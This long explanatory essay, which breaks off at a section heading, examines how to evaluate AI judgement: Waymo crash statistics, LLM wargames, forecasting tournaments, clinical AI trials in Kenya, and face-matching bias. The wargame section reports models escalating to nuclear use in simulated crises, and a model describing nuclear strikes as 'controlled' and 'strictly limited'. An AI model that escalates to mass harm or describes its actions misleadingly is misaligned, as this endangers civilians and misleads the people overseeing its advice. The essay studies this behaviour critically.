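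Both kinds of comparison leave out some harm. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that tried to pass a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell to the road below. Waymo's comparison excludes this crash because it covers only surface streets. On those streets, it also excludes crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo. This exclusion matches police data, which don't list untouched vehicles either, but it would hide any tendency of Waymos to cause crashes between other people.

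### How much three crashes can show

Waymo reports that through June 2026 its cars had 95% fewer crashes (55 fewer) with a serious injury or worse than expected from human drivers. This implies about 3 crashes, against an expected 58. A count as small as 3 can vary a lot by chance.

If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the average is *m*, the probability of exactly *k* crashes is

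e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!

When 3 crashes are observed, the 95% interval for the true average is 0.62 to 8.77 crashes. The lower limit is the average at which 3 or more crashes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the average at which 3 or fewer would be equally rare. Dividing these limits by the expected 58 crashes gives 1% to 15% of the human rate, a reduction of 85% to 99%.

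Waymo's results to December 2025 also imply 3 serious crashes, as do those to March 2026.

| Data to | Million miles | Expected from human drivers | Observed | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 171 | 38 | 3 | 92% | 77–98% |
| March 2026 | over 220 | 48 | 3 | 94% | 82–99% |
| June 2026 | 271 | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The count of serious crashes didn't rise during Waymo's last 100 million miles. The earlier rate would have produced about 1.8 more on average, with about a 17% chance of none, so this could easily be luck. Missing police reports could also contribute, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it and lists it as "unknown" until then. If five of the "unknown" crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 86%.

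The intervals also don't include uncertainty in the human baseline. More than half of the 58 expected crashes come from San Francisco, where the two groups' injury baselines differ so much. If Waymo's baseline for serious crashes there were 3.6 times too high, the expected total would fall to about 35 and the reduction would be 91%, with an interval of 75% to 98%. Baseline error is therefore unlikely to account for all of Waymo's advantage in serious crashes, though the exact size of that advantage is uncertain.

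Chance affects the estimate much less for injuries of any severity. Waymo's figures imply about 183 crashes against 1,024 expected, which gives an interval of 79% to 85% for the reduction. The correction for unreported crashes alone moves the estimate by eight points, more than the width of that interval.

### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Deaths are even rarer. If a fleet has driven *n* miles without one, the 95% upper bound on its death rate is the rate at which it would have a 5% chance of recording no deaths over that distance. If the expected number of deaths is *m*, the probability of none is e^(−*m*), which is about 5% when *m* is 3. The upper bound is therefore about 3/*n* deaths per mile, a result known as the rule of three.

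The US death rate in 2023 was 1.26 per 100 million miles, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories*. To show that its rate is lower, a fleet must drive 3/1.26 × 100 million miles, or about 240 million, without a death. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the national rate fell to 1.10 in 2025, which raises the requirement to about 270 million miles.

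Even a fleet with half the human death rate of 2023 would have only a 22% chance of driving 240 million miles without a death. After one death, it would need to drive about 380 million miles in total to show that its rate was below the human rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles.

The national rate is also a poor match for city taxis, since it includes rural roads and freeways and counts people killed, not vehicles involved. Teoh and colleagues' data provide a closer baseline of 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles for human drivers on the city streets they studied. At that rate, about 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles studied. Human drivers would have averaged 1.1 over that distance and had none about a third of the time, so Waymo's record was weak evidence. Waymo has since driven much farther, but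 it doesn't yet report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result.

Waymo has reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its system replacing one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Like the diagnostic studies, this test puts the AI and a person in the same situation, but it includes only situations where someone died with people driving. It can't reveal failures in situations that people usually handle safely, such as stopping for a school bus, which Waymo's cars have sometimes failed to do.

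## Assessing judgement in crises that cannot be replayed

Nobody knows how the Cuban Missile Crisis would have ended if Kennedy had bombed the missile sites instead of ordering a blockade. The crisis happened only once, unlike the driving tasks that Waymo's cars repeat over millions of miles. The same problem arises with a city's decision to evacuate before a flood, or a company's one large merger. Because researchers can't replay such decisions, they have experts and models play the same simulated crisis, ask a model the same question many times, have experts assess the model's reasoning, or collect forecasts and check them against what happens.

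### Experts and models in the same game

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a wargame with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The models they tested are long out of date, but few later studies have used real experts. Each team advised the US president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan, where a US aircraft carrier group faced a crowd of small Chinese militia vessels. The president wanted to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order.

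In the first move, the teams recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams had to plan what to do next. There were 21 possible actions across the two moves, and the designers made sure none was the best choice.

Three OpenAI models then played the same game separately, each playing a whole team and writing out the players' discussion before choosing actions. For 16 of the 21 actions, there was no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With 48 human teams, the comparison could have missed some real differences.

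Counting matches also gives opening fire the same weight as any other action. GPT-3.5 had the most matches, yet it was more likely than the other two models to fire at Chinese vessels. It did so more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation.

All three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon select targets. After the misfire, all three favoured increasing domestic defence production. The simulated players rarely disagreed with one another, and describing them all as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to their choices. The models therefore simulated individual people poorly, even where their average choices resembled those of humans.

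Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six newer models with graduate students in four simulations, three about international tensions and one about a wildfire in the United States. A group of students played each country or organisation, choosing one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. The models made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Random choices from such menus would match the students' choices 17% to 33% of the time, so the second-round agreement was at about chance level.

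The study's design could partly explain why models and people agreed less in the second round, which Solopova and colleagues suggest happened because the crisis had become more complex. The wildfire simulation had the highest agreement but only one round, so its absence lowered the second-round figure. The students also discussed the first round's results before choosing again, while each model had to give its choices for both rounds at once. And because only one group of students played each role, we can't know how often a second group would have agreed with the first.

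### Games without human players

The most alarming results come from simulations without human players. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 simulation by Rivera and colleagues in which models ran eight countries for 14 simulated days. The models tended to escalate suddenly, sometimes to using nuclear weapons, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in the escalation.

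In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. Of the three all-out nuclear attacks, one was deliberate and two happened because the game randomly escalates some actions to simulate accidents.

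GPT-5.2 escalated much further and won more often when a game had a deadline. Without one, it lost all four of its games against the other models, and its median peak escalation was 175 on a scale where 450 marks the first use of nuclear weapons. With a deadline, it won six of eight games and its median peak was 900. This may be Payne's most useful finding, because comparing a model with itself requires no human baseline. It suggests that a model can appear restrained in one test and be dangerous in another. However, the games with deadlines also had different storylines, which may explain part of the change.

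The rules encouraged escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that made a concession could therefore expect to lose territory.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found far less nuclear use when they gave eight models single decisions instead of a long contest. In 76 escalation scenarios, each posed in many versions, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its responses but made nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

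These percentages aren't directly comparable with Payne's, which count games. An average game in Payne's tournament involved about 31 decisions, so even an independent 2% chance of nuclear use at each decision would result in nuclear use in almost half the games. The rules and the presence of an opponent probably account for much of the remaining difference. Jensen and colleagues had no human players either, and they acknowledge that their scenarios have no correct answers.

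### Does more escalation mean worse judgement?

These studies don't establish that models escalate more than people would in the same position, let alone that they have worse judgement than human leaders. Payne cites the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues as showing that models were significantly more aggressive than experts, but its results were mixed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less aggressive than the experts when they chose without first simulating a discussion. Simulating one made them more aggressive and brought them closer to the experts' level. Only GPT-4o tended to go beyond that level.

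Even a clear difference from the experts wouldn't show who was right, because the game had no best action. The experts weren't especially peaceful either. Human teams that de-escalated in the first move had an estimated 65% chance of acting aggressively in the second.

Payne's games define success in a way that rewards territory and doesn't count civilian deaths, a standard few people would want a government to follow. Escalation often worked by that standard. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models by escalating steadily, while the more restrained GPT-5.2 lost all of its own. Judging by wins alone would therefore rate GPT-5.2's judgement as worse than Claude's.

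People may also behave differently in a game than in a crisis. Payne suggests that intense fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that models may lack this fear. But experts playing a game in a seminar room have little to fear either. A fair comparison for the 95% figure would be experts playing Payne's game under the same rules. The absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 is a poor substitute, and Payne points out that it may be partly due to luck.

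*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares models' actions in a simulated dispute over Greenland with what governments did in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. The people in that record faced real consequences, but their crises were different, and we can't tell from the record whether their decisions were wise.

Another approach is to judge decisions by a standard that doesn't depend on human behaviour. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) measures the legal risk and civilian harm of models' decisions in simulated conflicts. A model that orders an unlawful attack on civilians has failed, even if an expert would have done the same. This standard can rule out some decisions, but it is less helpful for choosing between two lawful ones.

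The escalation studies are a good reason not to give these models authority over weapons, because a single error could do enormous harm. But they are weak evidence about whether a model would advise a government better or worse than its officials do.

### Repeated runs and expert ratings

Asking a model the same question several times can reveal poor judgement even when nobody knows the right answer. Jensen and colleagues gave each model every prompt five times. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and the rate ranged from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others.

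Suppose a model is given the same situation five times and recommends a nuclear option twice. If nuclear options are wrong in that situation, 40% of its answers are wrong. If they are right, the other 60% are wrong, so at least 40% are wrong either way. This reasoning fails only if both kinds of option are about equally good, which is hard to believe when one of them is a nuclear strike.

A consistent model can still be biased. Gemini was the most consistent model on the escalation prompts, but it also chose nuclear use most often. The multiple-choice format isn't the only cause of inconsistency, since *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) found a great deal of it when models wrote recommendations in their own words. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, so it is unknown whether experts would be more consistent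 on the same scenarios.

Experts can also rate the reasoning behind a decision, for example by checking whether it gets the facts right, anticipates the opponent's response and leaves a way to back down. This keeps luck in the outcome from affecting the rating, but experts may rate a bad choice highly because the explanation is persuasive. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 described a series of nuclear strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited". In the simulations by Solopova and colleagues, the models' explanations mostly emphasized stability and cooperation, even though their actions became more severe in the second round. It is therefore better to rate the action and the explanation separately.

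Raters may also disagree. Two experts working with Jensen and colleagues independently classified 40 recommendations that models had written themselves. For eight of them, the experts disagreed about whether the recommendation was closest to the model's usual multiple-choice answer. They would probably disagree more often about whether a recommendation was wise.

### A forecasting tournament with live ventures

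Forecasts can be checked against what happens. In tests on past events, however, a model may have seen the outcome in its training data or may find it in a later article. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes one such test in which this second kind of leak affected 1.65% of search results. A prospective test avoids both problems because all participants make their forecasts before the outcome exists.

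In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) used this design to compare models and people on a business decision. Both received the same anonymous summaries, each about 500 words long, of 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, and predicted which would raise the most. All the projects had launched after the models' training data ended, and the researchers publicly registered the predictions before the results were known.

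Each of 19 models compared every pair of the 30 projects in both orders, making 870 comparisons. The researchers ranked the projects by how many comparisons each one won. They also had 346 managers judge three pairs each, and combined the managers' choices into one ranking. Three investors, all current MBA students or recent MBA graduates, each ranked all 30 projects on paper while on camera, so that they couldn't use AI.

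The main score was the rank correlation between the predicted and actual order. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. The researchers also calculated the share of project pairs ranked in the right order and how much money a forecaster's top five projects raised compared with the actual top five.

| | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|
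| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |

According to the paper's introduction, the best investor ranked about 60% of pairs correctly. Smelser (2026) repeats this as three in five in *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*. The results section gives 67%, which fits a correlation of 0.45 better.

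Gemini's lead over the managers was statistically significant (p = 0.001), while its lead over the best investor narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.063). Gemini was also picked as the best of 19 models after the results were in, which tends to exaggerate its lead. But the models' average correlation was 0.51, still slightly above the best investor's, so the result doesn't depend on Gemini alone.

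The human forecasters were a fairly weak comparison group. Three recent MBA students can't represent experienced venture capitalists, and the managers made only about 1.2 judgements per comparison, so their ranking gained little from the averaging that makes crowds accurate. Even so, the managers were much better than the investors at identifying the biggest successes. The largest project raised $481,926, about 41% of the top five's total, so a forecaster's result on that measure depended heavily on spotting that one project.

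Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 other projects, but only with models. The comparison with humans therefore covers 30 projects over one weekend. Crowdfunding also has no opponent who reacts to the decision, as a rival government would.

### Scoring probabilities

The participants only chose which project would win, so the tournament couldn't test whether they knew how uncertain they were. That matters in a crisis, where a 10% risk of attack may call for a different response from a 60% risk. Forecasts given as probabilities can be tested for this with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecasts and the outcomes. A lower score is better.

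Suppose an AI and an expert each forecast two events in a war. The ceasefire lasts the month, but the port does not reopen.

| | Outcome | AI's forecast | AI's squared gap | Expert's forecast | Expert's squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceasefire lasts | 1 | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Port reopens | 0 | 40% | 0.16 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Brier score | | | 0.085 | | 0.05 |

The expert has the better score, but if the port had reopened, the AI would have scored 0.185 and the expert 0.45. The expert's score would then have been worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Two forecasts are far too few to show who is better.

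Scores also need a reference point, as *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) emphasises. If a type of crisis leads to war 5% of the time, a forecaster who always says 5% will score 0.0475 on average, which looks excellent even though the forecasts don't distinguish one crisis from another.

ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasting, includes questions about armed conflict. Epoch AI notes that it asks only about outcomes not yet known. In an earlier round, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put the best systems roughly level with superforecasters.

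Good Judgment objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that the superforecasters answered different questions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasting, but the objection is fair, and the institute acknowledges the problem.

On ordinary questions about world events, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, a gap easily explained by chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. However, four of the professionals still beat every individual AI in the 2026 results.

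Leaders in a crisis need conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if they choose a particular option. These are harder to make than ordinary forecasts, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists them among the field's remaining challenges. They also have the same selective labels problem as the bail studies, because events can only test the forecast for the option taken. Kennedy chose a blockade in 1962, so a forecast of how Khrushchev would respond to an air strike could never be scored, while a forecast of his response to the blockade could have been scored within weeks.

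## Testing whether the AI improves decisions in real use

Many of the comparisons so far scored the AI's answers on their own. In practice, a doctor or judge usually sees the AI's advice before deciding and may use it badly, so a system that beats experts on written cases may do little to improve their decisions. Researchers can test whether the AI improves decisions in stages, starting with live cases in which it can't affect anyone and ending with a randomised trial.

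### Shadow running and supervised pilots

In shadow running, the system runs on live cases but nobody sees or acts on its output. This shows whether it can process real records, how often it would raise an alarm and how its advice compares with what people decided. Shadow running can't show how people would respond to the advice.

In a supervised pilot, a small group uses the system while others check its output. This can reveal confusing screens, slow responses and frequent bad advice. But a pilot has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the system improves decisions.

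Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, used both methods with AI Consult, a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes for errors. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training plus an internship and often can't consult a senior colleague. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases from an early version of the tool and found no harmful advice in the 99 they could assess. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with harmful advice in up to 3% of cases, or about 30 visits a day in a network with 1,000 daily visits.

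Clinicians used the early version in only about 60% of visits, because they had to ask for its advice. Penda rebuilt it to run automatically and show a green, yellow or red signal. A clinician had to acknowledge a red alert but could overrule it. When many clinicians began using the new version at once, it became too slow to be useful, a problem that earlier testing had not revealed. Engineers then cut the average response time to under three seconds.

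Penda also ran the tool in shadow mode for clinicians who didn't have access to it, so that Penda could count the visits in both groups that ended with an unresolved red alert. In the first month, the rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who saw the alerts, so the alerts were changing very little, although Penda's reviewers found them generally sound. In response, Penda coached clinicians and told them how they ranked against their colleagues. They resolved many more alerts afterward.

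### Randomising by case, clinician or site

A randomised trial provides the missing comparison group. Randomising by case, as the Wisconsin bail trial did, is the most efficient design because the same person decides with and without advice. But people can learn from the advice and apply it to cases where they don't receive it. At Penda, the share of visits in which the tool initially gave a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see its alerts. If those clinicians had used the tool for only half their patients, the other half would probably have benefited too.

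Contamination occurs when clinicians apply what they remember of a tool's advice to patients in the comparison group, and it usually makes the tool look less useful than it is. Suppose a tool cuts treatment errors from 20% to 15%, but a fifth of the comparison patients get the same benefit because their clinician remembers earlier advice. The comparison group's error rate falls to 19%, and the measured benefit shrinks from five percentage points to four. The trial then needs about 56% more patients to detect it.

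Randomising by clinician avoids this problem, although colleagues may still share what they learn. Randomising whole clinics mostly prevents that as well. However, patients who share a clinician or clinic tend to have similar results, so each additional patient provides less information. If each clinician sees *m* patients, and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clinicians, then *n* patients are worth only

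*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The table applies this formula to a trial with 9,347 patients, 103 clinicians and 16 clinics, assuming that ρ is 0.01 for both clinicians and clinics.

| Randomised by | Units | Worth this many independent patients | Main route of contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | 9,347 | 9,347 | Clinicians remember earlier advice |
| Clinician | 103 | About 4,900 | Colleagues talk |
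| Clinic | 16 | About 1,400 | Staff move between clinics |

### Two studies in Kenyan clinics

Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, and Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits from January to April 2025. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a trial in 16 Penda clinics (numbers in the table above), reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomised by clinician to reduce the risk of contamination between the groups. Their main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

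| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Encouragement to use the tool | Coaching and rankings | None added |
| Quality of notes with the tool | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 74% higher, of an appropriate treatment plan 71% higher |
| Patients' results with and without the tool | 3.8% and 4.3% not feeling better | 2.2% and 2.0% with treatment failure |

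The notes improved in both studies, but neither study found a significant difference in patients' outcomes. Treatment failure was slightly more common with the tool, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician its odds were 23% lower, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment is reasonable because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other, including one with 90 patients in the AI group and 585 in the comparison group. Still, this is weak evidence of a benefit, because the reduction appears only after adjustment and even then isn't statistically significant.

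The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Failures were so rare that a trial would need more than 21,000 independent patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.5%. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions could require over 100,000 patients. They conclude that a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible.

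Another possibility is that the tool improved the notes more than the care. It checks notes, and the experts judged quality by reading them. In the randomised trial, 76% of feverish patients in the AI group got antibiotics, compared with 79% in the other group, so this treatment decision differed little between the groups. However, this comparison included only 315 patients.

OpenAI funded the 2025 study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model rated the visits instead of the physicians, the measured reductions in errors were larger (19% for diagnosis and 22% for treatment). This may be because GPT-4.1 shares standards with GPT-4o, the model that gave the advice. The study tested the tool together with coaching, so we can't tell how much the tool alone would have reduced errors.

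The randomised trial may have underestimated the benefit for other reasons. It began four days after the earlier study ended, so any clinicians who moved from the AI group to the comparison group would have kept what they had learned. A 14-day outcome also misses some important benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer credited the tool with prompting a referral for an infant with an unusual heart sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Sending that child home might not have led to a treatment failure within 14 days.

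### Over-reliance and under-reliance

The Kenyan clinicians seem to have had more trouble with under-reliance (rejecting right advice) than with over-reliance (following wrong advice). An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the randomised trial and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. The panel considered the clinicians' response justified in 28.4% of cases. A newer model would probably give better advice than GPT-4o, but that wouldn't help much if clinicians didn't act on it.

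Knitza and colleagues tested Prof. Valmed, diagnostic software certified for medical use in the European Union, by giving 82 physicians in Germany and Norway three written cases of rare rheumatic diseases, according to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026). Half could use the software, while the rest used their normal resources. Physicians with the software took 94 seconds per case instead of 206, but their first choice of diagnosis was right in 33.3% of cases, compared with 35.0% for the others. Over-reliance on the software appeared substantial and under-reliance uncommon.

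These percentages represent 42 correct answers in each group, out of 126 with the software and 120 without. Even treating every answer as independent, the interval for the difference runs from about 14 points worse with the software to 10 points better. The trial therefore shows that the software saved time, but not that it left accuracy unchanged. Because there were only three cases, the result also depends heavily on which diseases the researchers chose.

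Physicians who used the software were 57% confident on average, far above their accuracy. But the comparison group was also overconfident, and Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports no significant difference in confidence between the groups. The trial therefore doesn't show that the software caused the overconfidence.

*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which medical students using a language model were more accurate than both students using conventional resources and the model alone. The students with the model took longer than the other students, at 505 seconds per case instead of 287. They may have spent the extra time checking the model's suggestions, though the trial wasn't designed to test that.

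### Independent judgement with a tiebreaker

Alternatively, the person can decide before seeing any advice. The AI judges the same case separately, and if the two agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. The result is the same as a majority vote among two people and the AI, but the second person judges only some of the cases.

Suppose each person is right 75% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Writing *h* for a person's accuracy and *a* for the AI's, the accuracy of this procedure is

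*ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*ah* = 0.60 + 0.1125 + 0.15 = 86%.

The terms cover cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the tiebreaker agrees, and where only the AI is right and the tiebreaker agrees. The tiebreaker, a second person, is needed in 35% of cases.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) compared this procedure with ordinary AI advice. They used 10 existing datasets containing 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, predicting rearrest and spotting faked videos. For the tiebreaker procedure, they combined decisions people had made without AI. The procedure was more accurate than people with AI advice in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

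The explanation is that people usually kept their own answer when the AI disagreed with them. In 21% of all cases, the AI disagreed with a person's own judgement and was right, but people given its advice switched to its answer in only 34% of those cases. In another 13% of all cases, the AI disagreed and was wrong, and people kept their own correct answer in 80% of those. Rejecting correct advice (under-reliance) therefore caused errors in about 14% of all cases, and accepting wrong advice (over-reliance) in less than 3%. Independent tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right.

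However, the tiebreakers also sided with the AI in 53% of the disagreements where it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was 11.9 points less accurate than people with advice. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. This overall advantage would be of little value if the AI's errors were the most dangerous ones. But the procedure caught a larger share of positive cases in all ten datasets, which matters where a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

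The procedure also fails when people have almost no skill at the task. In four of the datasets, some people saw the AI's advice with explanations, in 16 different versions. The tiebreaker procedure did better than 11 of these versions, about as well as two and worse than three. All three were used for spotting fake hotel reviews, where people without AI were right only 51% of the time.

The comparison somewhat favors the tiebreaker procedure, because it uses more human work. A second person had to judge 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The procedure's advantage might shrink if people with AI advice could also consult a colleague that often. Nobody in this study worked under the procedure, and a tiebreaker who knows that a colleague and the AI disagree may decide differently. In an emergency, there may be no second expert available or no time to ask one. When a second expert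 can be consulted, Berger and colleagues' results suggest making the most skilled person the tiebreaker.

### Advice that changes who gets the blame

Albright's study of bail judges suggests that people may also follow advice to protect themselves from blame. The study covers 2011 to 2013 in Kentucky, where judges could already see a prediction of each defendant's risk. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to demand money bail from anyone with a low or moderate predicted risk. The risk calculation stayed the same, so the recommendation added no information about the defendant for judges who already used it.

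Albright compared the change in decisions just below the cut-off for high risk, where the new recommendation applied, with the change just above it. Across all low- and moderate-risk cases, decisions without money bail rose by about 50%. But the policy also required judges to consider the predictions, which they had apparently used in only about 80% of cases before. After allowing for this, the recommendation itself increased decisions without money bail by 30–40% in borderline cases. Even among people facing minor charges with no recorded risk factors, whose low risk was already obvious, these decisions rose by about 15 percentage points.

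*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) shows mathematically how the fear of blame can make decisions worse. Suppose a wrongful release is 9 times as bad as a needless detention. A judge should then release anyone whose risk is below 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. But suppose a wrongful release against advice also brings the judge personal blame, which the judge considers as bad as 10 needless detentions. When the advice is to detain, the judge's threshold then falls to 1/(1 + 9 + 10), or 5%. The judge will therefore detain a person with an 8% risk, although the harm to everyone else hasn't changed.

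McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that a system should sometimes give no recommendation when it is least certain, so that people can use what they know without fear of contradicting the system. A trial should test the advice in exactly the form that people will see, because a trial of risk scores can't predict the effect of adding recommendations. People may also follow the advice only to protect themselves, so closer agreement with it isn't a sign of success.

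### The dispute over keeping doctors in the loop

If people use AI advice badly, another option is to let the AI decide. In August 2026, the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and two others. They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They expect that AI alone will soon provide better care at these tasks than physicians with or without AI. They also argue that where AI is consistently better than people, human attempts to correct its errors tend to make the results worse.

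The American Medical Association (AMA) insists that physicians remain central to care. Its chief executive, John Whyte, objects that some of the studies behind the essay are simulations and that others contradict its conclusion, such as a February 2026 study in which most members of the public struggled to get the expertise they needed from chatbots (Landymore, *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper Finding AI Is Now Outperforming*, 2026). Emanuel answered that the forecast concerns AI four years from now, when it will be much more advanced (IT之家, *《美国医学会杂志》一论文称AI已超越人类医生，引发行业反对*, 2026).

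Whether a doctor improves on the decisions of a more accurate AI depends on how often the doctor's overrides are right. Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 yes/no cases and a doctor overrides it in 100. If the AI was wrong in 60 of those 100, the final decisions are right in 920 cases. If it was wrong in only 30, they are right in 860. When a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" are equally bad, the doctor helps only if more than half the overrides are right.

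Berger and colleagues' averages support Emanuel's position on this point. In about 24% of all cases, people kept their own answer when the AI disagreed, and they were right in only about 43% of those cases. The AI alone would have been roughly 3.5 percentage points more accurate than people with its advice. It would also have been about as accurate as the tiebreaker procedure, because tiebreakers outvoted it about as often when it was right as when it was wrong. But these are averages over very different tasks, and in some datasets people with advice did better than the AI.

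The medical trials are less clear. Physicians using Prof. Valmed were exactly as accurate as the software alone, while the medical students did better than their model alone. Both trials used written cases, in which someone had already collected the facts. The February study matters here because an AI working alone has to get those facts from patients, who may not know what to mention. A better system could ask better questions, so the study is a stronger objection to letting chatbots of that period work alone than to a forecast for 2030.

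Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, accepts that AI will eventually learn to make sense of messy real cases. He objects that the essay he is criticizing gives too little weight to what physicians do besides diagnosing and choosing treatments, and to how much patients value that work. His objection depends partly on what counts as good care, which comparing diagnostic accuracy can't settle.

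Whyte is right that the evidence from real care is thin. None of the trials described here let an AI treat patients alone, and the large Kenyan trial shows that better-rated decisions don't guarantee a measurable benefit to patients. But these trials also don't show that a supervising physician makes care safer, which weakens the AMA's position. A direct test would randomise patients to a physician, a physician with AI, or AI alone, perhaps for adjusting blood-pressure medication, where errors usually show up in time to correct them. Such a trial would need special legal arrangements in the United States because, as epocrates points out, regulation and liability assume a supervising human and there is no way to bill for care without a clinician.

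## Checking decision records for unequal errors between groups

An AI system can improve decisions on average and still fail one group of people badly. British police use face-matching software to search a national database for suspects. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of this software with photographs of 401 volunteers and about 180,000 custody images. At one setting, 2.7% of searches for a person who wasn't in the database returned a false match. The rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, it was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men.

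At a stricter setting, the software made no false matches in any group, but it found the right person in 92% of searches instead of 99%. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that forces complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, and successfully lobbied to use the biased one.

The laboratory could count every error because it knew who was in each photograph. Most audits have to work from the records of a live system, which often lack some outcomes and don't always show which group a person belongs to.

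### Choosing the groups and the harm

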